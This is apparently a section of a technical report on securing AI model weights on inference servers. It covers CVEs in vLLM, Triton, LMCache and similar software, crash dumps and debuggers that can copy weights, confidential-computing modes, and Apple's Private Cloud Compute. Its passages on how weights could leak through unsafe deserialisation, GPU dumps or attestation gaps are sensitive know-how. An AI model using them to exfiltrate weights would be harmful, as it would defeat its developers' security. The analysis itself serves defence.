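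Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, reports a second flaw that let outsiders exhaust a server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a vision model. This can stop the service but doesn't reveal the weights.

CVE-2025-9141 was much more dangerous because vLLM's tool-call parser for the Qwen3-Coder model ran part of the model's output as Python code. A user who could get the model to write a suitable tool call could run code on the server. The flaw appeared in version 0.10.0 and affected only servers that used this parser. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed it in August 2025.

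Filtering users' requests wouldn't reliably have stopped this attack, because the harmful text came from the model. The parser only converts text into structured text, so it didn't need to run on the same machine as the weights. If it had run on a separate gateway, the same mistake would still have exposed users' conversations, but it wouldn't have let the attacker run code on the machine holding the weights. Version 0.10.0 also had the flaw in API-key checking, so an attacker might not have needed an account.

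### The Triton chain

In August 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in Triton's Python backend: CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. The backend uses shared memory to exchange data with the main server. One flaw revealed information about this memory in an error message, and missing checks then let outsiders access it. An attacker without an account could combine the flaws to take over the server, and Wiz named model theft as one consequence. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

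The Python backend can run models itself, and then it must be on the machine with the weights. When it only prepares text for TensorRT-LLM, it could run elsewhere. Triton's public shared-memory feature, which the chain also used, lets a client on the same machine pass data without copying it. A node that serves remote users does not need this feature.

### Unsafe messages between processes

In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that several inference servers had the same flaw in how they handled internal messages. BeyondMachines' *"ShadowMQ" exploit pattern reported in major AI frameworks* names vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Modular Max and Meta's Llama software. These programs received messages through ZeroMQ, a networking library, and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can carry code, so anyone who could reach the receiving socket could run code in that process.

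Oligo found that developers had copied the faulty code from one project to another. In SGLang, the file had a comment marking it as taken from vLLM. Copied code doesn't show up as a dependency in a dependency graph or a software bill of materials (SBOM), so an operator who searched for the original project by name would have missed the copies.

The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that can't carry executable instructions, and vLLM moved its users to a newer engine without the faulty code. Modular Max fixed the flaw, which was in an experimental cache agent, in version 25.6, according to GitLab's *Modular Max Serve has Unsafe Deserialization vulnerability*. The pattern has kept appearing since then, and OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) records it in the scheduler of KTransformers, another inference server, in July 2026.

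Some of this code, unlike a tool-call parser, has to share a machine with the weights because the GPU workers need to receive instructions. But the workers don't need a format that can carry code, and they don't need a network port when all the processes are on one server.

### The LMCache flaw

LMCache is an add-on that stores KV caches so that vLLM and similar servers can reuse them. On October 7, 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2026-105192, which it rated 9.8 out of 10. The flaw let anyone who could reach LMCache's standalone server run code on it without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the flaw affected versions from 0.3.9, released a year earlier, to 0.5.5. The cause was again pickle data arriving over ZeroMQ.

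By default, the standalone server accepts connections only from its own machine, but LMCache's Kubernetes example opened it to the whole network. The official container images ran it with full administrator rights inside the container. No fix was available at first, but by October 16 version 0.5.6 had replaced pickle with a restricted format, closed the example to outside connections and stopped running the server as administrator, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026).

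A KV cache contains information about users' prompts, not weights, so the code that stores it doesn't need to read the weights. LMCache can also run inside a vLLM process, where it opens no port and attackers could not reach this flaw. But code in that process can read any weights there, so a different flaw in LMCache would be more dangerous. Running the cache server on its own machine would avoid both problems, but would require sending the caches over a network. An operator who doesn't need shared caches can leave LMCache out, since vLLM has its own cache for prompts that begin with the same text.

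### Why operators spread a model over several servers

Some models are too large for one server. Many of the largest are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. For example, Tencent's Hy4-preview has 770 billion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. Expert parallelism can place the experts on different servers, which then exchange activations at every mixture-of-experts layer.

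Operators also split the work by stage. Reading a prompt, or *prefill*, involves a great deal of arithmetic. Generating the answer, or *decode*, is limited mainly by how fast the GPU can read the weights from its memory. If both stages share GPUs, a long prompt can delay everyone else's answers. In *disaggregated serving*, one group of servers does the prefill and another does the decoding:

1. A prefill server reads the prompt and fills the KV cache.
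2. A *connector* in vLLM sends the cache to a decode server, or to a storage service that the decode server can reach.
3. The decode server's scheduler checks how much of the prompt the transferred cache covers.
4. The workers load the cache into GPU memory and generate the answer.

The transfer usually relies on an outside library. NIXL, from NVIDIA, moves data between GPU memory, CPU memory and storage, and typically uses UCX to send data over the network. Mooncake, from Moonshot AI, does a similar job and can also pool the memory of many servers into one large cache. LMCache can use NIXL for its transfers.

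The KV cache for Llama 3 405B takes up about 0.52 MB per token at 2 bytes per value, because each of the 126 layers stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each for each of 8 attention heads. A prompt of 10,000 tokens therefore produces a cache of 5.2 GB, or 645 MB on each of eight GPUs. If each GPU had a 400-gigabit connection, transferring the cache would take about 13 milliseconds.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the cache would have to pass through the CVM, at about 10 GB per second for each GPU. Copying it out would take about 65 milliseconds, and the receiving server would need time to copy it in. That delay is tolerable because it occurs only once per prompt. Transfer delays would be a bigger problem for expert parallelism, which exchanges data between GPUs in layer after layer for every token.

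### How much of the training network returns

| | One server | Experts on several servers | Separate prefill and decode servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL or similar code in the workers | Over NVLink | Over NVLink and the network | Mostly over NVLink |
| RDMA drivers and card firmware | Not needed | Needed | Needed for fast transfers |
| Cache-transfer library | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
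| Data between servers | None | Activations, sometimes weights | KV caches |

Serving a model across several servers uses most of the same network software as the training cluster, and disaggregation adds a library that training doesn't use. Inference doesn't exchange gradients or constantly gather weights, as training does. But vLLM and SGLang can both move or copy busy experts to other GPUs to balance the load, so plaintext weights can cross the network during inference too. An operator can turn this off at some loss of speed.

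Software reused from training can also behave in ways that don't suit an inference server. PyTorch's TCPStore helps the processes of a distributed job find one another. vLLM reused it for cache transfers, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that it listened on every network interface even when the operator had specified one address. PyTorch's developers called this behaviour intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it. Listening on every interface makes sense on a closed training network, but an inference server also accepts connections from outside. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-47277* rates the resulting flaw as only moderate because Red Hat's products keep vLLM servers on an isolated network by default.

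Many of the worst recent flaws in inference servers were in optional features, most of them for work that spans several servers:

- vLLM's cache transfer through Mooncake allowed remote code execution until version 0.8.0, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025).
- LMDeploy, another inference server, had a similar flaw in disaggregated serving. Action1's *CVE-2026-76850* notes that it didn't affect servers with this feature off, and that version 0.16.0 fixed it.
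- Orca Security found two flaws in SGLang that allowed code execution without a login, one in disaggregated serving and one in the generation of images and other media.
- SGLang's backup system for expert parallelism had another, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026).

All of these flaws involved unsafe unpacking of data from the network. Researchers may have found so many partly because they were looking for one known pattern, so the list doesn't prove that the rest of the code is safer. But a node without these features would have avoided several critical flaws without patching.

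Large operators also add a layer above the inference servers. NVIDIA's Dynamo, for example, sends requests to suitable servers and coordinates prefill and decoding. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* (2026) lists 930 merged sets of changes, 24 of which could break existing installations, from 125 contributors to that release. Dynamo's router and parsers can run on machines that don't hold the weights, but its GPU Memory Service has to run on the nodes that do, because it manages their GPU memory.

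### When one server is enough

Serving a model requires none of this network software if its weights and KV caches fit in one server. The table compares the size of the weights with the total memory of eight GPUs.

| Model and precision | Weights | Eight H100s (640 GB) | Eight H200s (1,128 GB) | Eight B300s (over 2,000 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 8 bits | 405 GB | Fits | Fits | Fits |
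| Hy4-preview, 8 bits | 770 GB | Too large | Fits | Fits |
| Llama 3 405B, 16 bits | 810 GB | Too large | Fits | Fits |
| Kimi K2, 8 bits | About 1,000 GB | Too large | Fits, with little room for caches | Fits |

The space left for caches limits how many users a server can handle. With the 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B, eight H100s have at most 235 GB left, enough for about 455,000 tokens of cache at 2 bytes per value. That is three or four conversations at the model's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, or several hundred short ones. Storing the cache at 1 byte per value would double the number of tokens that fit.

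A service that outgrows one server doesn't always need to connect its GPUs across servers. Gordic notes that for models without experts, an operator can run independent copies of vLLM and divide the requests among them. Each copy needs an ordinary network connection to receive requests, but not RDMA. vLLM can also break long prompts into pieces and process them alongside other users' answers, which reduces the delays that disaggregated serving is meant to avoid.

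Running a mixture-of-experts model on one machine is less efficient than spreading its experts over many GPUs. Spreading them leaves more memory for caches on each GPU and lets each expert process more tokens at a time, so a large provider may serve far more users with the same hardware. AI companies generally don't publish the sizes of their private models, so outsiders can't tell how many would fit on one server.

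A single server also holds the whole model in one place. When Meta divided Llama 3 405B between two inference servers, an attacker who controlled one of them could read only about half of the weights from its GPUs. On a single-server node, one successful attack exposes all of them. Such a node is therefore worth choosing only if the operator uses the smaller software stack to make that attack much harder. Installing vLLM with all its optional features does not do this.

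## Debuggers, profilers and crash dumps

Some of the tools engineers use to diagnose crashes in training and serving programs record only timings, sizes and function names. Others copy memory, which can include weights, into an unencrypted file.

### Interruptions in Meta's training run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training job for Llama 3 405B, which ran on up to 16,384 GPUs, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused more than half of them. Software bugs caused 54, and network switches and cables caused 35. Six came from silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without reporting an error.

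A single stalled GPU can hold up thousands of others, all of which appear to be waiting. To find the faulty one, Meta used a PyTorch feature that keeps a running record of recent collective operations, with their durations and the code that started them. The record contains no weights. Engineers could also turn on more detailed tracing in a running job by changing a setting, without new code or a restart, so a hash of the job's software wouldn't show how much the job was recording.

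Automation handled most of the failures. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days.

### What each tool saves

| Tool | What it saves | When it runs | How to keep weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU core dump | Most of a program's CPU memory | After a crash, if the system allows it | Turn it off, or mark regions to skip |
| Kernel crash dump | The whole machine's CPU memory, usually filtered | After the kernel crashes | Filter out program memory and cached files |
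| GPU core dump | GPU memory and the state of GPU threads | After a GPU error or on request; off by default | Set flags that skip memory |
| CUDA-GDB | Whatever the engineer asks for | On request | Remove the debugger and block others |
| Process checkpoint | A program's CPU and GPU memory | On request | Leave the tool out |
| Profiler | Timings, sizes, names and hardware counters | On request | Its reports normally contain none |
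| PyTorch memory snapshot | Sizes and addresses of memory blocks | On request | It contains none |

A *core dump* is a file containing a crashed program's memory. By default, Linux saves the memory that the program allocated, but usually not files that it only mapped into its address space. A CPU core dump can contain weights if the loader copied them into ordinary memory, but it doesn't normally include GPU memory.

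If the Linux kernel crashes, a second kernel can start from a reserved area of memory and save the first one's memory as a crash dump. An eight-GPU server can have 2 TB of CPU memory, so administrators usually filter the dump. Red Hat's default filter leaves out program memory and cached files, where weights are most likely to be.

CUDA-GDB, NVIDIA's extension of the standard Linux debugger GDB, can pause a GPU program and read its memory. A related setting stops the GPU at an error and keeps its memory intact until an engineer attaches the debugger.

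*Process checkpointing* saves a running program so that it can resume later, perhaps on another machine. Unlike the training checkpoints described earlier, it copies the whole process, not just the model's state. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint tool waits for the GPU to finish its current work, copies GPU memory into CPU memory and releases the GPU. CRIU, an open-source Linux tool, can then write the process to disk, including the copied GPU memory. The program needs its memory to resume, so a setting that skipped the weights would stop it from resuming properly.

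Profilers mostly collect measurements. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems records when each GPU program ran and how many bytes each transfer moved. Nsight Compute studies individual GPU programs in more detail. It often has to run a program several times, so it temporarily saves and restores the data that the program changes. It therefore handles plaintext data while it runs, although its report contains measurements. PyTorch's memory snapshots list the size and address of each block of GPU memory, with the code that requested it. Files like these can still reveal much of a model's architecture.

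### A full dump from an 80 GB GPU

GPU core dumps are off by default. NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* explains that, once enabled, they include by default every memory region the dump software can access. A full dump from an H100 can therefore reach 80 GB.

Eleven such files are large enough to hold the 810 GB of Llama 3 405B. A thief would need more, because GPU memory also holds caches or training data and each GPU holds only part of the model.

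| Use of Llama 3 405B | Weights per GPU | Dumps needed for the whole model | Maximum total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference at 8 bits on 8 GPUs | 51 GB | 8 | 640 GB |
| Inference at 16 bits on 16 GPUs | 51 GB | 16 | 1.28 TB |
| Training, 128 GPUs per copy | 6.3 GB | 128 | 10.24 TB |

vLLM runs one process per GPU, so an error on one GPU would usually produce one file. But weights don't change during inference, and files from different crashes fit together. Old dumps that nobody deletes could add up to the whole model. In training, the weights change between crashes, so the pieces would match only approximately.

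The location of the files depends on the tool. The GPU driver writes its dump to the program's current directory by default. In *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), vLLM developer Kaichao You suggests sending the file to persistent storage because containers often disappear after a crash. A full dump there would contain a plaintext copy of the weights, even if the checkpoints are encrypted, and backup software might make more copies.

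CPU core dumps go to a *crash handler*. On many Linux systems this is systemd-coredump, which saves them as files or in the system journal. Ubuntu's handler, Apport, puts crash details and logs in a report for developers. Kernel crash dumps usually go to a local disk or a network server.

Kaichao You considers full GPU dumps impractical for large models and recommends flags that skip GPU memory. The smaller file still identifies the GPU program that failed and the type of error. vLLM's developers used this method on a bug in their support for the GLM-4.5V model. The original error message pointed to the communication code, but the dump showed the fault was in a different GPU program. For harder bugs, Kaichao You advises reproducing the fault in a small example, which wouldn't need the real weights.

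The serving program can't always enforce this choice, because dump settings can come from environment variables. According to NVIDIA's documentation, variables set before CUDA starts permanently override later requests made through the program's own interface. Someone who controls how a container starts could therefore turn on full dumps without changing its code. An operator needs to lock these variables as well as the software image.

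vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* shows how engineers can also request a dump from a GPU program that has hung but not crashed. This option is off by default too, and operators can leave it off on inference nodes.

### Microsoft's Storm-0558 inquiry

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 personal accounts. The group, which investigators link to China, forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) originally blamed a crash dump:

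1. A signing system crashed in April 2021. Microsoft's software should have kept the key out of the dump, but a timing error let it in.
2. Microsoft's scanning tools failed to notice the key.
3. Staff moved the dump from an isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which had an internet connection.
4. The hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

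Microsoft had no logs of the theft and called this the most probable explanation. On March 12, 2024, it added a correction saying it had not found any crash dump that contained the key. Its leading hypothesis was still that mistakes had let key material leave the signing system and that the hackers had accessed that material in a debugging environment. Microsoft also said that its rules did not prohibit moving dumps out of the production environment at the time, but now do.

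The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the hackers obtained the key, despite investigating 46 hypotheses. The board also criticised how long Microsoft took to correct its published explanation. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that the explanation was inaccurate, and that it had realised this soon after publishing it. It corrected the post four months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

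Two years later, a large company with an isolated network could not rule out that a dump had leaked the key, though the case is not evidence that one did. Staff had been free to move dumps, and the relevant logs no longer existed.

A limit on outgoing data is much more likely to stop a full GPU dump containing weights than a signing key, because the dump can be 80 GB and the key is tiny. But a scanner that looks for passwords and keys would probably not recognise weights, so an operator would have to search for samples of the model's own data or block large dump files altogether.

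### Flaws in Linux crash handlers

A crash handler is normally a privileged component because it needs high privileges to read the memory of other users' programs. It becomes a direct handler when a crashed program's memory contains weights.

In May 2025, the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed a *race condition*, an error that depends on the timing of events, in each of the two main Linux core dump handlers. CVE-2025-5054 affected Apport, and CVE-2025-4598 affected systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. Both let local users read the core dump of a program that runs with higher privileges than their own. Qualys showed that an attacker could obtain password hashes this way.

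Galland (2025), in *Apport local information disclosure vulnerability fixes available*, rates the flaws 4.7 out of 10 and considers their practical impact limited. The flaws exposed only programs that change privileges when they start. Serving programs normally don't do this, so the flaws would not have leaked weights directly. However, an attacker who cracked an administrator's password hash might have logged in and reached the weights.

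The handlers' developers released updates, and the kernel's developers gave handlers a reliable way to check that the process they examine is the one that crashed. *Local information disclosure in apport and systemd-coredump* (van der Waa, 2025) reports that a kernel developer added this feature to all the stable kernel series. Administrators who couldn't update could turn off dumps for the affected programs. Debian's default installation wasn't affected because it includes no crash handler. Operators can also leave the handler out of an inference node, and NVIDIA's file list for its minimal guest doesn't include one.

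### Data left in GPU memory

Weights can also outlast the program that used them. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw, CVE-2023-4969, in some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs didn't clear local memory, a small, fast area for data in use, before another program could read it. An attacker running a program on the same GPU could see what the previous program had left there. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, gives the size of this area as tens of kilobytes to several megabytes.

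The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD graphics card. They could recover about 181 MB of data per query, enough to reconstruct the model's answer. They estimated that one pass through the model exposed about 80 MB of weights, under 2% of the more than 4 GB the model needs at 5 bits per parameter. They used the fragments to identify a public model, whose full weights they could then download. They didn't try to assemble a private model from many queries.

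Qualcomm's fix was a firmware update, Imagination's was a driver kit update, and Apple confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between programs. Administrators have to turn this mode on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once. For the MI300X, a data center GPU, version 6.2.4 of AMD's ROCm software added the fix for programs on the same machine.

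NVIDIA confirmed that the flaw didn't affect its GPUs. In confidential mode, its firmware also erases the GPU's memory at startup and when a customer's virtual machine shuts down. A node that gives each GPU to a single serving program would have avoided the flaw on any brand, because no second program could read what the first left behind.

### What confidential mode turns off

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that memory dumps and performance counters could get around the protection of an accelerator's enclave. NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts several such features:

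- It disables the GPU's performance counters, because they could reveal what the GPU is doing.
- It disables JTAG, a hardware connection for debugging chips.
- It limits the baseboard management controller to basic data about the card's health.
- It blocks Nsight Systems.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the first three restrictions, and NVIDIA's operations guide describes the fourth. The guide also warns that CUDA's own timings become inaccurate in this mode, so engineers lose some information unrelated to the weights.

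These restrictions don't stop software inside a confidential virtual machine (CVM) from copying its own memory. A guest kernel can still produce core dumps, and an ordinary debugger can still run in the guest. The operations guide doesn't list GPU core dumps among the unsupported features, so an operator should assume they may work. If the guest writes a dump to an unencrypted disk, the host can read it. The developer therefore has to turn off dumps, debuggers and process checkpointing in the approved guest image.

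AMD and Intel processors also have a debug setting for CVMs that lets the host examine the guest. The CPU's attestation report records this setting, and a key service should refuse any guest that has it on.

NVIDIA's GPUs have a similar option called *CC-DevTools*, which turns the performance counters back on so developers can profile their programs under conditions close to confidential mode. NVIDIA wrote in a 2023 post that this option disables security protections, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write in an NVIDIA white paper, updated in 2025, that all encryption paths stay on. The mode may have changed between the two documents, but neither supports using it with secret weights.

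According to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100, the GPU's attestation report identifies developer mode, and attestation then fails. In normal confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready, usually after attestation. Developer mode marks the GPU as ready automatically, so a program that skips attestation would run without warning. To protect the weights, the key service has to withhold the decryption key unless attestation succeeds.

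The host can request a mode change, but it takes effect only when the GPU resets, and the firmware then erases the GPU's memory. A hostile administrator could therefore put a node into developer mode but would lose the weights already on the GPU, and the key service shouldn't release them again.

### How much diagnosis an inference node can give up

Operators can remove the tools that copy memory from an inference node with little loss, since other nodes can take over while it restarts. The node's logs can still record error codes, temperatures and the name of the program that failed. To investigate further, engineers can run the same software on a test machine with random weights of the same size. Apple goes further and removes general diagnostic access from its Private Cloud Compute servers.

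Random weights won't reproduce every fault. Some errors appear only with particular values, for example when a number grows too large for its format, and others appear only under real user traffic. Engineers may take longer to find these errors, and a company that can't tolerate a longer outage could keep one restricted machine for debugging with real weights. That machine would need the same protection as a training cluster.

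Debugging tools are harder to remove from training than from inference. Most of Meta's training interruptions came from hardware, and engineers can usually find a broken GPU or cable from error codes and timings, without reading weights. But researchers also have to explain why a model has stopped improving or started producing invalid numbers, which often requires examining weights and gradients directly. These problems may depend on thousands of GPUs and weeks of earlier training, so a small test machine can't always reproduce them.

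Operators of a training cluster can leave full crash dumps off by default and require a second person's approval to turn them on. They can send any dump to encrypted storage inside the cluster and delete it after a set time. These controls keep copies from spreading, but an engineer with a debugger attached to the training process can still read the part of the model in that process's memory.

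## Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a stripped-down inference node

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it to protect users' data from the servers' operator, including Apple's staff, rather than to keep model weights secret. It is still a useful test of how far a company can cut down the software on an inference node, because Apple rebuilt that software and lets outsiders inspect it.

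### What Apple removed and what stayed

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 overview of the design, describes servers built on Apple's own chips. As in an iPhone, the chip includes a *Secure Enclave*, a separate processor that guards encryption keys. The operating system is a reduced version of iOS and macOS. Apple wrote new machine-learning software in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors. The overview mentions Swift specifically for the layers that control and dispatch requests, so the GPU programs that multiply the weights may use another language.

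| Part of an ordinary server | On a PCC node |
|---|---|
| Remote shell | Removed |
| Debugger and developer mode | Removed |
| General-purpose logging | Replaced by audited logs with a fixed structure |
| Monitoring tools | Replaced by a small set of metrics |
| Loading or compiling new code while running | Blocked |
| Machine-learning framework | Replaced by Apple's inference software |
| Boot firmware and kernel | Kept, in Apple's versions |
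| GPU driver | Kept, in Apple's version |
| Setup and fleet-management programs | Kept |

Apple's overview doesn't discuss the GPU driver, but Apple's research version of the node runs models with macOS graphics software, so there is still a GPU software layer.

The block on new code is stricter than anything on a typical Linux server. Every program that runs on a node must be on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nothing can change it while the node is running. A framework that compiles programs during a job, as PyTorch can, would conflict with this rule.

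Apple can still change a node's behaviour without changing its code. The contents page of Apple's security guide lists "runtime-configurable properties" and files that nodes receive from the cloud, according to a copy on ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' policy documents.

### How a device checks a node

Before a device sends any data, it checks that the node is running software that Apple has listed publicly:

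1. Apple records the hashes of each software release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. When the user makes a request, a load balancer suggests a few available nodes. It has no information that identifies the user.
3. The device checks each node's certificate and attestation, and compares the attested hashes with the log.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it.
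5. A node runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request.

Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry. Devices may therefore trust a release for weeks before anyone outside Apple can examine it.

### Source code, binaries and sizes

Apple publishes every production image as binaries, including the operating system and applications. The images also include the bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware unencrypted, a first for an Apple platform.

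Only some of the source code is available, under a limited-use licence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* (2024) lists four of the projects:

- *CloudAttestation* creates and checks the node's attestations.
- *Thimble* includes the program on the user's device that enforces those checks.
- *splunkloggingd* filters the logs that leave a node.
- *srd_tools* contains tools for running the node software in a virtual machine on a Mac.

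There seems to be no published line count for the whole node. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed Apple's repository at 1.49 MB in April 2025, mostly in Swift. That size isn't an estimate of the trusted computing base (TCB), because the repository includes code for users' devices and research tools but omits much of the node's software.

Outsiders also can't rebuild the binaries from source and compare the results. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the binaries lack symbols, which makes them harder to analyse. A researcher can confirm which software a node runs but has to reverse-engineer much of it to learn what it does.

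### Which measures also protect weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping users' data secret and keeping the model secret as separate aims of confidential inference. Many of Apple's measures serve both aims, but some of the most distinctive protect only users' data.

| Measure | Does it protect weights? |
|---|---|
| No remote shell or debugger | Yes, it removes easy ways to copy memory |
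| Only approved code can run | Yes, unless an attacker can get code approved |
| Fixed logs and metrics | Yes, they leave fewer ways to send data out |
| Separate process for reading requests | Yes, a flaw there doesn't directly expose the model's memory |
| Inspection of hardware and tamper switches | Yes, against physical attacks |
| Attestation to users' devices | Only if the release of the weights also depends on it |
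| Deletion of requests after each answer | No |
| New storage keys at every restart | Only for copies on that storage |
| Hiding which user sent a request | No |

Apple spreads requests over many nodes so that an attacker who takes over one sees only a small share of users' data. This does little to protect model weights, because every node that holds a whole model has the same weights. If Apple splits a large model among several nodes, an attacker would need to take over all of those nodes to get the full weights, but not the whole fleet.

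Apple also protects model files against tampering the same way it protects the operating system. This stops an attacker from substituting a different model, but doesn't stop anyone from reading the original.

The checks on users' devices have a similar limit. If someone inside Apple approved a program that exports weights and left it out of the public log, iPhones would refuse to send requests to that node, but the program could still read any weights already there. To prevent this, Apple would need a key service that rejects unlogged software. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a thief would then have to break the same protections that guard users' queries.

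Apple's bug bounties reflect its priorities. It offers up to $1 million for running code remotely with full permissions and up to $250,000 for access to users' requests. No published category specifically covers stealing weights, although Apple will consider any serious security problem.

### What outside researchers have found

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the flaw most relevant to a stripped-down node, a path-handling error in the setup program *darwin-init*. This program is the first ordinary process to run when a node starts, and the error let an attacker write files with full administrator rights during startup. In Apple's research environment, the Sentry researcher used the error to redirect the node's operating data to an outside server. In the published source code, a function that should have validated part of the configuration was empty.

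Apple paid $150,000 for the report of the flaw. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an attacker would have needed a privileged network position to exploit it, and PCC release 5E290.3 fixed it. ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator, reports that the exposed data included token counts and response times but not the text of prompts or answers.

The researcher didn't extract any weights, and the rule against unapproved code should still have prevented an attacker from starting a new program. But even a small node needs a component to set it up, and the one Apple uses, darwin-init, is privileged and runs before many of the node's other protections. Apple's fixed logging format also offers less protection if an attacker can choose where the logs go.

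Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on users' devices and tested how Apple's servers responded to altered access tokens. They could use some "one-time" tokens two to five times. The servers also accepted a longer-lived token with an invalid signature. Apple's published server code includes a check for this, but the check was apparently switched off in production, so reading the source code isn't enough to establish how the servers behave. An attacker would still have needed a valid one-time token, and the finding doesn't directly affect weights.

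*The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated a more basic limit of attestation with a small simulation of two approved image-processing programs. Both passed the same attestation checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 KB of data per image. The researchers used this data to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly.

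The simulation didn't use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple does this. The two programs also had different hashes, so a reviewer who read both could have told them apart. An approved inference program could likewise answer every request correctly while copying the model's weights.

### Outside models and hardware

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company built its latest models with technology from Google's Gemini family. The most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. Google Cloud identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. The servers also use Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX.

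Apple kept its own servers for other requests and may be updating them. iClarified's *Leaked Images Show Alleged Apple M5 Server for Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports unconfirmed pictures of a chassis with up to 32 boards.

The Google Cloud version copies several features of the original. A separate process reads each incoming request, and the system regularly restarts the inference software that users share. The encryption keys are kept in another confidential virtual machine (CVM) that receives no outside input. Apple devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple says it will publish all the binaries. The full protections were due to be phased in during a preview period in summer 2026.

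A CVM is designed to exclude the host operating system and firmware from the TCB, but Apple includes them because an attacker who controls the host might still learn something through side channels. Apple's list of trusted software is longer than NVIDIA's list for its minimal guest partly because Apple is more cautious about what confidential computing can exclude.

The move also changes who can threaten the weights. Apple controls the servers in its own data centers, but in Google Cloud its models run on another company's machines, so isolation from the host matters for the models as well as for users. In its announcement, Apple discusses only the protection of user data.

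Husain and Nguyen describe another use of PCC. Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph came from a real camera, uses PCC to turn raw sensor data into a finished picture. If the same nodes did this and ran language models, machines that hold weights would also contain image-processing code. Apple could avoid that by using separate nodes for each task.

### Google's and Meta's services

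Google and Meta offer similar services for private AI requests. Google's Private AI Compute combines AMD's SEV-SNP with Google's own AI chips (TPUs), according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that compares several designs. Google has not published the service's binaries or source code, so outsiders can't check its TCB as they can Apple's.

Google didn't use its own Axion server processors in its first confidential TPU system. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (2026) suggests this was probably because Google's audited confidential software runs only on x86 processors. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google also plans for this memory to work across devices. That would require storage that outlasts a request, which Apple deliberately avoids in Private Cloud Compute.

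Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features in WhatsApp, uses CVMs on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Its hardware is therefore closer than Apple's or Google's to that of an ordinary confidential inference node.

| Service | Processor | AI accelerator | Suppliers of main and security chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple servers | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| PCC in Google Cloud | Intel | NVIDIA | Intel, NVIDIA, Google |
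| Google Private AI Compute | AMD | Google | AMD, Google |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD | NVIDIA | AMD, NVIDIA |

### The effect of a single supplier

Apple supplies the chip, firmware, operating system and inference software on its own servers. In an NVIDIA DGX B300, firmware from at least five companies could plausibly reach the weights, not counting the operating system and serving program. A description of PCC in an audit report by EY (2026) defines the trusted computing base (TCB) as the Apple chip and its related software. However, that definition concerns users' data, and a TCB for weights would also have to include the systems that store and deliver the model.

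Even for software that handles users' data, counting Apple as the only supplier leaves out some outside code. Sentry found that darwin-init unpacks files with libarchive, an open-source library that Apple didn't create. According to the EY report, Apple also builds and deploys the node's software with Bitbucket, GitHub and Jenkins, alongside its own tools. Here, libarchive and those three outside tools count as upstream code. Apple is responsible for the finished product, but an attacker could still start by compromising one of its suppliers.

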